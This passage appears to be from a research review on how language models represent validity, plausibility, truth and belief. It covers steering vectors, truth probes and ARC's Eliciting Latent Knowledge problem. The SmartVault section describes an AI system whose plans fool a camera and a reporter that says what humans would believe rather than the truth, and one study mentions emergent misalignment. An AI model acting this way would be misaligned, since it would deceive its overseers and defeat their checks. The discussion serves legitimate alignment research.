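When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step before answering, its content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 93% on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, and from 68% to 87% on invalid arguments with plausible ones. Across all the models, the effect was significantly smaller with reasoning, although Qwen3-32B, which already had little bias, did not improve.

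The cosines between the validity and plausibility vectors, however, did not differ significantly between the two ways of prompting (p = 0.625), and steering across tasks still worked. This result doesn't prove that the overlap was identical, but nothing suggests that it fell along with the content effect. Two models, or one model under two prompts, can therefore have similar overlap and very different amounts of conflation.

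A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model answers "valid" when *e* + 0.6*p* is positive, where *e* is its evidence that the argument is valid and *p* is 1 for a plausible conclusion and −1 for an implausible one. If a quick judgement of a valid argument with an implausible conclusion gives *e* = 0.4, the total is −0.2 and the model answers wrongly. If written reasoning raises *e* to 1, the total is 0.4 and the model answers correctly, although plausibility has the same weight. This fits the team's plots of the activations, in which arguments lay further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" after reasoning.

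Overlap still helped predict the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, with prompting method as a second predictor, and allowed for differences between models. Each 0.1 increase in the cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (β = 0.557, p = 0.017). At the same cosine, the content effect was 0.188 higher when models answered directly.

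For a cosine of 0.55, the regression therefore predicts a content effect of about 0.05 with reasoning and 0.23 without. Going from the lowest to the highest cosine in the two main models, 0.48 to 0.64, would add only 0.09 to the predicted effect. Overlap helped predict the content effect, but whether the model had reasoned first was a better predictor. The slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01, and all the data come from ten models in three families. Models with more overlap may also differ in other ways that affect their logic.

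### A vector that reduces the effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They averaged the activations over all the validity prompts, subtracted the average over all the plausibility prompts, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. This cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B (at layer 43) and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. The reported accuracy of the steered Qwen3-14B, 96.70%, may be a copying error, because it exactly matches the figure for step-by-step reasoning in the paper's main table. The team chose the layer and the multiplier because they worked well on this task, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new arguments.

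The team describes this as disentangling the two concepts and takes its success as further support for their account. But they added the same vector *v* to every activation. If the average activations for valid and invalid arguments are *m*⁺ and *m*⁻, the difference between them afterwards is

(*m*⁺ + *v*) − (*m*⁻ + *v*) = *m*⁺ − *m*⁻

The validity direction at that layer, computed from the same grouping of arguments, is unchanged, and so is its cosine with the plausibility direction. The vector must therefore reduce the bias through its effect on later layers. This is a second case in which conflation fell without a matching fall in overlap, at least at the layer where the team intervened.

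Steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy over the four kinds of argument only slightly, from 81.62% to 82.21%. Together with the content effect, these averages imply the following accuracies.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Plausibility and validity agree | Plausibility and validity conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 99% | 64% |
| Answering directly, with the vector | 86% | 79% |
| Reasoning first | 99% | 90% |

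The vector weakened plausibility's influence on the model's answers, which helped when plausibility pointed to the wrong answer but hurt when it pointed to the right one. Reasoning, by contrast, improved the model's judgement of validity itself.

The vector may mainly strengthen the model's representation of which task it is doing. The validity prompts contained premises and the words "valid" and "invalid", while the plausibility prompts contained a single statement and the words "true" and "false". *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that differences in task format entirely explained why a probe could perfectly separate three kinds of reasoning.

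Other methods reduce the content effect by emphasizing an argument's form. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models towards their activations for abstract versions of the same syllogisms. *Thinking in Schemas* (2026) does not steer activations, but has the model work out the logical form of the premises before applying it to the concrete argument. Both results suggest that models can separate form from content when guided to do so.

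### Entangled concepts or a shared answer

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility because their representations of the two are entangled. But the overlap could instead come from the answers. Answering "valid" or "true" accepts what the prompt presents, while answering "invalid" or "false" rejects it. The validity and plausibility vectors, taken at the last token before the answer, may therefore share a component that represents acceptance.

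Suppose the model has separate axes for validity, plausibility and acceptance. If the validity vector is (1, 0, 1) and the plausibility vector is (0, 1, 1), their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, about what the team found, even though the validity and plausibility axes are perpendicular. The controls would not reveal the shared acceptance component, because calling a request harmless or a term broader does not mean accepting a claim.

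The team grouped the examples by the model's own answers, which may also have contributed to the overlap. Because Qwen2.5-32B is biased, about 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid, so its validity vector contains some plausibility. After the model reasoned, however, the two percentages differed by only about three points. If the grouping were the main source of the overlap, the cosine should have fallen sharply. A shared acceptance component would remain, because the model still has to give the same kinds of answer.

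In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that asking for a verdict can create such a common direction. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate correct sums from incorrect ones. When the prompt contained only the sum or statement, these probes transferred poorly to facts about cities. When the prompt first asked "Is the following correct?", they transferred almost perfectly to simple facts. The question probably made the model prepare the same kind of answer for both, rather than confuse arithmetic with geography.

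A few neurons may account for much of that answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute. Replacing the activations of one or two neurons with their values from the opposite statement removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the models' preference for the right answer. One of the four models was Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest content effect in the syllogism study, so researchers could test whether the same neurons also account for its answers about validity.

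A shared acceptance component doesn't explain the bias by itself. Something also has to activate it when a conclusion is plausible, even though the question is about validity. The model might evaluate the conclusion automatically, and the result might affect its answer. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern outside logic. Models that had to do a second task at the same time often wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a sentence had an implausible meaning.

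On this account, a model could represent an argument's validity correctly and still give a biased answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found this kind of mismatch in questions about cause and effect. Models were given evidence that contradicted common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on questions that agreed with common sense recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

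There is also evidence that a model can represent validity separately from plausibility. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 arguments, half of them valid, and the model answered "yes" to every one. Probes could still separate the valid arguments from the invalid ones. In the most useful cases, the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones but with their roles exchanged. On these, the probes scored 0.915 when the model had seen the premises and 0.592 when it had seen only the conclusion (0.5 is chance). Plausibility alone can't explain that difference. Because the model answered "yes" regardless of content, the result doesn't establish what happens when plausibility biases an answer.

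### What would decide between them

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the conflation comes from the training data. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so models see few valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Researchers could test this idea by training small models on texts with different proportions of valid arguments from false premises. But a smaller content effect would not show whether a model had learned to separate the two concepts or to keep plausibility out of its answer.

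Reversing the question would help more. If half the prompts ask whether an argument is valid and half ask whether it is invalid, "yes" no longer always means "valid". In the example with three axes, the validity vector is (1, 0, 1) for the first question and (1, 0, −1) for the second, so averaging them leaves (1, 0, 0). Researchers could do the same for plausibility, asking whether a statement is true in half the prompts and whether it is false in the other half, and then measure the cosine again. If most of the overlap disappeared, that part came from the "yes" and "no" answers.

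The models would have to be able to answer the reversed question correctly. Villuri and colleagues found that negating their question reduced Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 38%, below chance, and that using arbitrary letters as answers made some larger models get nearly every answer backwards. Researchers should therefore check accuracy on both versions of the question before comparing vectors.

Low overlap after this correction would still not show how plausibility causes the mistakes. To find out, researchers could train a probe for validity on syllogisms with invented words, such as "All wugs are daxes", using the correct labels instead of the model's answers. The conclusions of these syllogisms are neither plausible nor implausible, so the probe could not succeed by detecting plausibility. Researchers would first have to check that the probe also works on arguments with real words that the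 model judges correctly.

The researchers would then apply the probe to arguments the model misjudged, such as valid arguments with implausible conclusions that it called invalid. If the probe classified most of them as valid, the model would have represented the distinction correctly but failed to use it in its answer. If the probe made the same mistakes as the model, and no other readout did better, plausibility would probably have distorted the representation of validity itself, as Bertolazzi and colleagues propose.

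## Whether a model separates what is true from what people believe

Researchers could measure how much plausibility biases a model's judgement of logic because they knew which arguments were valid. On many other questions, people can check a model only against their own opinions, so they can't easily tell whether it reports what is true or what people would believe. This matters once a model can detect something that people can't.

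Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses internally but that doesn't appear in its output.

### The vault and the diamond

In the SmartVault scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the video so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system uses that model to search for actions whose predicted videos would look good to people.

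Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal in either case, so people approve of both. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool those too.

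"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the predictor must still contain the information missing from the camera footage. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its internal state has to reflect the tampering. The report therefore considers training a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

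### Two reporters with the same training error

People can train the reporter only on situations they understand. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases also answers correctly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They define these precisely by assuming that the predictor and the person each use a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with probabilities. The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those positions and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. Translation is much harder when the two sets of concepts don't match so neatly. The human simulator takes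 only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Situation | Camera shows a diamond | A person concludes it is there | It is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | No | No | No |
| Obvious tampering | Yes | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | Yes | Yes | No |

When tampering is obvious, the camera image doesn't match whether the diamond is really there, so these examples train the reporter not to repeat whatever the camera shows. But a person's conclusion about the diamond is wrong only when the tampering is undetectable, and people would label those examples wrongly. Without those examples, a reporter that says what is true and one that says what a person would believe give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same training error no matter how many more examples of obvious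 tampering are added.

A few labelling mistakes would make the problem worse. If 10 of 10,000 training examples involve undetectable tampering and are mislabelled "the diamond is there", the direct translator's answers will disagree with 10 labels, while the human simulator's will match them all.

Training might still produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case.

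### What the predictor may contain

Whether a better reporter would help depends on how the predictor represents "the diamond is there" and "a human would think it is there".

Suppose the model represents both in overlapping directions, as in the earlier example, with (1, 0) for the diamond and (0.6, 0.8) for the person's conclusion. After undetectable tampering, the diamond is gone but the person still concludes it is there, so the activation is (0.6, 0.8). A readout along the diamond's own direction gives 0.6, compared with 1.6 on an ordinary day. That is still above a threshold of 0.5, so the reporter wrongly answers "yes". A different readout, (1, −0.75), can still elicit the correct answer, since it gives exactly zero.

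The training data isn't enough to identify that readout. In every training example, both statements hold or neither does, so the activation is either (1.6, 0.8) or (0, 0). The readout (1, −0.75), which recovers whether the diamond is there, and the readout (0, 1.25), which recovers the person's conclusion, both give 1 for the first point and 0 for the second.

The predictor may instead have only one variable for both appearance and reality, because the two never differed in its own training data. It then has no separate knowledge of reality to elicit, and a reporter can answer correctly only by luck. The fault should also show in the predictor's own output. If a plan hides the diamond's theft by putting a photograph in front of the camera and removes the photograph an hour later, a predictor that tracks only appearances may predict that the diamond will still be visible afterwards, whereas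 one that tracks the diamond will predict an empty pedestal. ARC's argument assumes correct predictions, so it doesn't apply to this predictor. Fixing the fault requires training the predictor on data in which appearance and reality differ.

Finally, the predictor may clearly represent both what is true and what a person would believe, while the reporter gives the person's belief. There is again knowledge of the truth to elicit, but this failure is the hardest to notice. The reporter is right whenever people can check it and confidently wrong after undetectable tampering, while the predicted videos remain accurate. The predictor doesn't have to represent the person's conclusion, because the human simulator can work it out from the video. Researchers could fix the problem by replacing only the reporter, if they could tell which reporter they had.

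### Anna's cup

The clearest evidence that language models separate belief from fact comes from tests where the text states both. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. On the belief questions, they gave the believed colour 82% to 100% of the time and the real colour at most 3% of the time.

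The team used distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed GPT-2 result, to look for the parts of the model's state that controlled these answers. At the answer token, they found a subspace that stores the colour. Copying its value from another passage changed the answer for both kinds of question. A subspace trained on only one kind kept, on average, 87% to 95% of its effect on the other in three models from different developers.

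Steele and colleagues found that the models separate what Anna thinks from what is true in other subspaces, also at the end of the question, which select the colour to use. They copied the selector for beliefs from a passage about a different object in a different colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour that Anna believed, rather than the colour in the other passage. A matching selector for reality worked the same way, and neither selector had much of the other's effect. A researcher who had not looked at these subspaces might have concluded that the models conflate belief and truth.

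Deleting a selector during normal runs showed that the model relies on it. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief selector reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, and deleting the reality selector reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. The two concepts share a representation here without being conflated, because the model stores both colours in the same form and uses a separate signal to choose between them.

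Models can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. In another test, an observer saw one character paint an object but not the other. In 99% of cases, changing which character the observer saw changed the belief that Qwen2.5-7B attributed to the observer. Three models with 7 billion parameters did this kind of task reliably, while three with 3 billion did not. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 open-weight models and found that only 34% were sensitive to what a character could know. It also found that larger models were more sensitive.

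The main limitation of the experiment with Anna is that the real colour is given in the text. The model has to keep track of two statements, whereas the vault's predictor has to infer where the diamond is.

### False beliefs held by the user

Models do worse when the false belief belongs to the person they are talking to. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou gives the example of a user who believes humans use only 10% of their brains. When ChatGPT was asked what fraction of the brain the user believes people use, it explained that the idea is a myth and didn't acknowledge the belief.

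Zou's team had developed a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact, which Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, first described. Some have the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?", where the answer is yes whether or not *p* is true. The later study of 24 models compared true and false beliefs, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the differences:

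| Models | Drop for a user's false beliefs | Drop for another person's false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that newer models were right about 95% of other people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's. A model that couldn't distinguish belief from truth would also fail on other people's beliefs, so that inability can't explain the newer models' results. They often corrected the user when they should have acknowledged the belief, perhaps because their training rewards correcting misinformation. They seem to have both answers available and give the wrong one. Older models' accuracy dropped more on other people's false beliefs, so real confusion is more plausible for them.

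These percentages are historical, since they describe models from 2025 and earlier. Newer models may still have trouble with related tasks. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a different test, in which models must identify who in a conversation has access to a piece of information, and found that recent models do worse than people.

### What a truth probe may detect

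When the text doesn't state the facts, researchers use truth probes, which they train on statements labelled true or false. These probes face the same difficulty as ARC's reporter, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones share many properties besides being true.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists some properties that coincide with truth on such data: being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe could score perfectly by detecting any one of these. A probe that detects scientific acceptance is close to a human simulator, because it tracks what scientists believe.

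Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across negation and rephrasing, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. In earlier work, they tested a probe from 2023 whose training data contained no negated sentences. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

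Contrast-consistent search, another early method, trains a probe on coherence alone, without labels. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, explain how it works. The probe gives a statement the probability *p*⁺ and its negation *p*⁻, and training minimises the average of

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For "The Sun orbits the Earth", a probe that detects truth might give 0.05 to the statement and 0.95 to its negation. A probe that detects what a medieval astronomer would have accepted might give 0.95 and 0.05. Both have an error of 0.0025, so optimizing for coherence does not favor a probe that detects truth over one that detects any consistent set of opinions.

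In newer work, Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the layer. In the same Llama model, they trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked negated statements almost entirely backwards, scoring true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" below false ones.

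One explanation is that the early layers mainly represent whether the two places belong together. A probe that detects this gets ordinary sentences right and negated ones backwards. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12. By the middle layers, where the probes handled negation well, the second direction dominated. A probe that only followed familiar word pairings would still have failed on negated sentences in those layers.

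Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions become unreliable when a model has to calculate intermediate results, as in arithmetic or counting how many of several cities are in Germany. That is discouraging for the vault, because the predictor could hardly look up in a single step whether undetectable tampering had occurred.

### Truth directions that shift with the conversation

A truth probe's score for a statement often depends on the text before it, although the statement's truth usually doesn't. Schouten and colleagues tested this in models from 2023 and 2024 by placing a premise before each hypothesis, for example that children are playing in water before the claim that the children are wet. The probes generally responded to the premise. But their scores also often changed when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated sentence or random characters, which should make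 no difference.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report larger and more systematic changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and found a direction in its representations that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. After a few examples, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones along that direction.

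The direction could therefore have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The two differ in opposite day, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a new direction that kept tracking the facts.

This direction also reversed on some subjects. The researchers replayed a conversation in which the model appears to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about chakras, the false answers now scored as more factual than the true ones. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

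A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, although the "factual" answers in that case are open to dispute. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role and has not changed what it believes. On this view, the direction represents something like "true according to the current speaker". Adding opposite day to the training data ruled out one alternative to truth as what the direction represents, but not this one. Adding more cases where truth and the speaker's view differ might rule it out too. The evidence is limited because the team measured the scores after the model had received an answer and could not easily test whether the scores influenced what it would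 have answered. They also tried only a few conversations.

### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, June 2026) tested the role-play explanation more directly. The team had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character's contemporaries believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on matching topics that those contemporaries would have rejected.

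This design keeps truth constant and varies only what people of the period believed. A probe told the two kinds of false statement apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with that of a truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, which is no more overlap than two random directions would have.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, as the pain studies showed, but the truth probe's scores support the same conclusion. Its average score was 0.41 for statements that were true and accepted at the time, −1.10 for falsehoods people believed and −0.97 for falsehoods they rejected. If the probe had detected what people believed at the time, the believed falsehoods would have scored well above the rejected ones.

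The scores are also evidence that the probe doesn't just track how likely a statement is to appear in text. Old books and histories of science mention the aether far more often than a falsehood nobody believed, yet the believed falsehoods scored slightly lower than falsehoods nobody believed. However, Sturgeon and colleagues didn't compare the scores with the model's own estimate of each statement's likelihood, and they accept that their truth probes may partly track likelihood or coherence.

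They then measured how far different kinds of training moved the truth probe's scores, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They tested whether the model would stand by a false claim by having it make the claim and then telling it that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
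|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper training started from a written account of the character's outlook and included self-descriptions in character. Training on harmful advice produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. The figures in that row come from different false statements, and the probe shift concerns claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows.

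Sample answers written in character made the model speak convincingly as Darwin, but it seldom defended his mistakes, so it clearly kept what is true separate from what Darwin would say. After the deeper training, the model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, although its probe scores moved less than half as far. This shows that probe scores and behaviour can also diverge.

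These results are hard to reconcile with the reversals Lampinen and colleagues found. Sturgeon's team also saw scores shift in the character's favour with only a prompt, but his mistaken beliefs still didn't score as true. The studies used different models, and the chakras conversation had the model assert the false claims at length, which may have a stronger effect than a description of a character. Nobody has yet run both experiments on the same model.

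### Truth or informed opinion

*Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some support for the optimistic view that language models do separate truth from belief, and that researchers only have to find the right readout. The paper trained models on documents containing false facts, then tested whether a standard truth probe would classify the implanted claims as true. It also searched for a different direction that would classify those claims as false and still recognise genuine truths. Such a direction existed for most of the implanted facts, but not for the most plausible ones. Even where a standard probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model may therefore still represent it differently from genuine truths. But the search used labels that the researchers had only because they implanted the facts themselves, and nobody has those labels in ARC's problem.

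A probe that contradicts the model's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because the contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew the truth and said something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. Across three sets of questions, most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one set, a group of factual claims on which GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe was right 71.0% of the time.

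Truth probes may detect likelihood, coherence or some other property that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. The simplest version of this objection is that they track familiar wording. That fits the results from the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied, but it fits the results from their middle layers and the scores for the aether much less well. A more serious objection is that the probes detect what a well-informed person today would accept. The role-play study can't rule this out, because truth and current informed opinion agree on every statement it used, including those about the aether, which physicists today reject.

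Testing a probe on popular misconceptions would help distinguish tracking truth from tracking what most people think. A probe that correctly rejects the claim that people use only 10% of their brains isn't tracking popular opinion, but it may be tracking expert opinion. To rule that out too, researchers would need correctly labeled statements that today's experts get wrong, and those experts by definition can't supply the labels.

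An experiment can get around this by giving the labellers less information than the experimenter has. Suppose a predictor learns from two cameras in a vault, but the labellers see video from only the first. The experimenter trains a reporter on days when the labellers are right, then tests it on days when the first camera misled them, using the second camera to check its answers. A reporter that repeats the labellers' mistakes on those days is probably simulating them. If another readout of the same predictor gets those days right, the predictor had the information and the reporter was reading something else. If no readout does, the predictor probably never represented the diamond separately from its image.

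## Matching a model's concepts to human ones

A reporter can tell people whether the diamond is in the vault only if something in the predictor's model of the world corresponds to what they call a diamond. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding what a human concept refers to in a system's own model. Measuring the overlap between two directions doesn't solve this problem, because the researcher has already decided which two concepts to look for.

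Matching a model's concepts to human ones matters for more than answering questions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people express their values in human concepts. A system that pursues those values has to connect its goals to its own versions of those concepts, and a record of how people use the words isn't enough to do that.

### A diamond through a change of physics

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given enormous computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition that involves no complicated human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

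Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why the task is still hard. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about what atoms are made of. Their system represents each atom as an object with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so an atom in a diamond is a type-6 object whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects. The system's goal is to maximize the number of such atoms.

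The system then finds evidence of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its new model has no type-6 objects, the count is zero whatever the system does, so the goal no longer favours any plan. If the system can only consider worlds made of basic atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence contains a giant computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to make diamond in the imagined world outside that computer.

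A person would simply start counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and notes that nobody had a formula for it. The step also requires deciding whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons, and the old model used type 6 for both, so it can't settle the question. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. Arbital compares the question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even a full description of a chimpanzee's brain wouldn't settle how much people should care about it.

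The problem can arise without new physics. A realistic system would describe the world at several scales, using concepts such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its goal could just as easily stop referring to them.

In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano called the difficulty an artefact of specifying the concept by hand, because a system that had learned what "diamond" means from its observations could use the same method to work out what the word means under its new physics. This is a good reason to have models learn concepts, as today's language models do. But the learning method still has to select among interpretations that fit every past observation equally well, and the same problem arises with the vault's reporter.

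### Translating from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt to automate the translation. In its example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

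The method looks for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back. With good maps, the agent can translate its situation into the other model, use that model to predict what an action will do and what the agent will see, and translate the predictions back. A search adjusts both maps until these predictions match the ones made directly in the original model as closely as possible. The best map it found from the new model to the old was as follows:

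| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with nearly equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The old right-hand end maps to the new one, so the goal survives. But if the goal were to stand in the old second place, the new third place would be worth half as much as the new second place, even though nobody decided that it should be.

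de Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. That holds for the two ends, but the published figures show that the middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The old model has no concept for it, and no choice of map can supply one.

### Three ways for concepts to differ

A model can merge things that people separate. If its only task is to predict a stone's hardness and clarity, it doesn't need to distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, though the difference may matter a great deal to a buyer. Measuring the overlap between representations can miss this merger. Suppose a researcher's pictures show the mined diamonds in rock and the grown ones in rings. The difference-in-means directions for the two kinds may then have a low cosine because of the rock and the rings, even though the model treats the stones themselves as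 one kind.

A model can also separate things that people merge. In 1763 people thought of jade as one stone, but it is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a model represents jadeite as (1, 0.3) and nephrite as (1, −0.3). The sign of the second number always identifies the mineral, even though the cosine of the two vectors is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, high enough to suggest that the model hardly distinguishes them. A researcher who labelled both as "jade" wouldn't think to compare them. If jadeite in the vault turned into nephrite, a reporter's answer that the jade was still there would be true but would omit the change that mattered to its owner.

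Finally, a model's boundaries may fall in different places from people's. Suppose people divide a 20-metre corridor into four equal parts, while a model divides it into five equal parts and stores only which part someone is in, using a perpendicular direction for each. People's second part, from 5 to 10 metres, covers 3 metres of the model's second part and 2 metres of its third. People's third part, from 10 to 15 metres, covers 2 metres of the model's third part and 3 metres of its fourth. If all positions are equally common, the average activations along the model's second, third and fourth directions are (0.6, 0.4, 0) for people's second part and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for their third.

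The cosine between these averages is only 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, but no readout can fully separate the two concepts. The model's state is the same everywhere between 8 and 12 metres, on both sides of the human boundary at 10, so a readout can only guess there. This stretch makes up 40% of the two middle parts of the human division, which limits the readout's accuracy to 80%. The model therefore conflates the concepts for some inputs and not others, despite the low cosine.

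### Whether more capable models would stop merging concepts

In the discussion about dog heads and car fronts, the participant who thought the network would treat the two as one thing also argued that such mergers should become less common as AI becomes more general. A system that had mixed up cars with roads could not plan to drive a car on the Moon, as a person can. Coping with unfamiliar situations requires concepts that can be combined in almost any way, so a network with too many bottlenecks for such concepts would never reach human-level general intelligence.

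The other participant replied that sharing may always benefit a network. Almost every feature of the world is rare, and a network may never have room to store all the useful ones separately. Some features also cannot occur together. A word in a sentence is a noun or a verb but not both, and a picture of a given size can contain only so many objects. Even an unusual input can't combine such features, so a network loses nothing by storing them in the same place.

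The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about conflation and the second is about shared representation. The idea of driving on the Moon combines only a few concepts. Representing every possible subset of a million concepts would take a million on-off neurons. But there are only about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose three concepts from a million, and 58 on-off neurons have enough patterns for all of them, including combinations nobody has ever seen. *Condensation and relevance* draws a similar contrast between compression that mashes all the information together and compression that sorts it into parts, so that typical questions need only a few of them. A general system must be able to retrieve each concept separately, which it can do without storing each one separately.

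Training may not produce such a flexible code. The toy model was most prone to interference in combinations missing from its training data. Greater capability also creates pressure to separate concepts only where the system's own tasks require it. Confusing cars with roads would spoil many plans, so we can reasonably expect that confusion to fade. But a model that never has to deal with a buyer could become far more capable and still treat mined and grown diamonds alike. Greater capability could even make the opposite mismatch more common, since a better chemist draws more distinctions like the one between jadeite and nephrite.

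### When two sets of concepts must correspond

Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take this as evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, and prove that under certain conditions two minds must do so.

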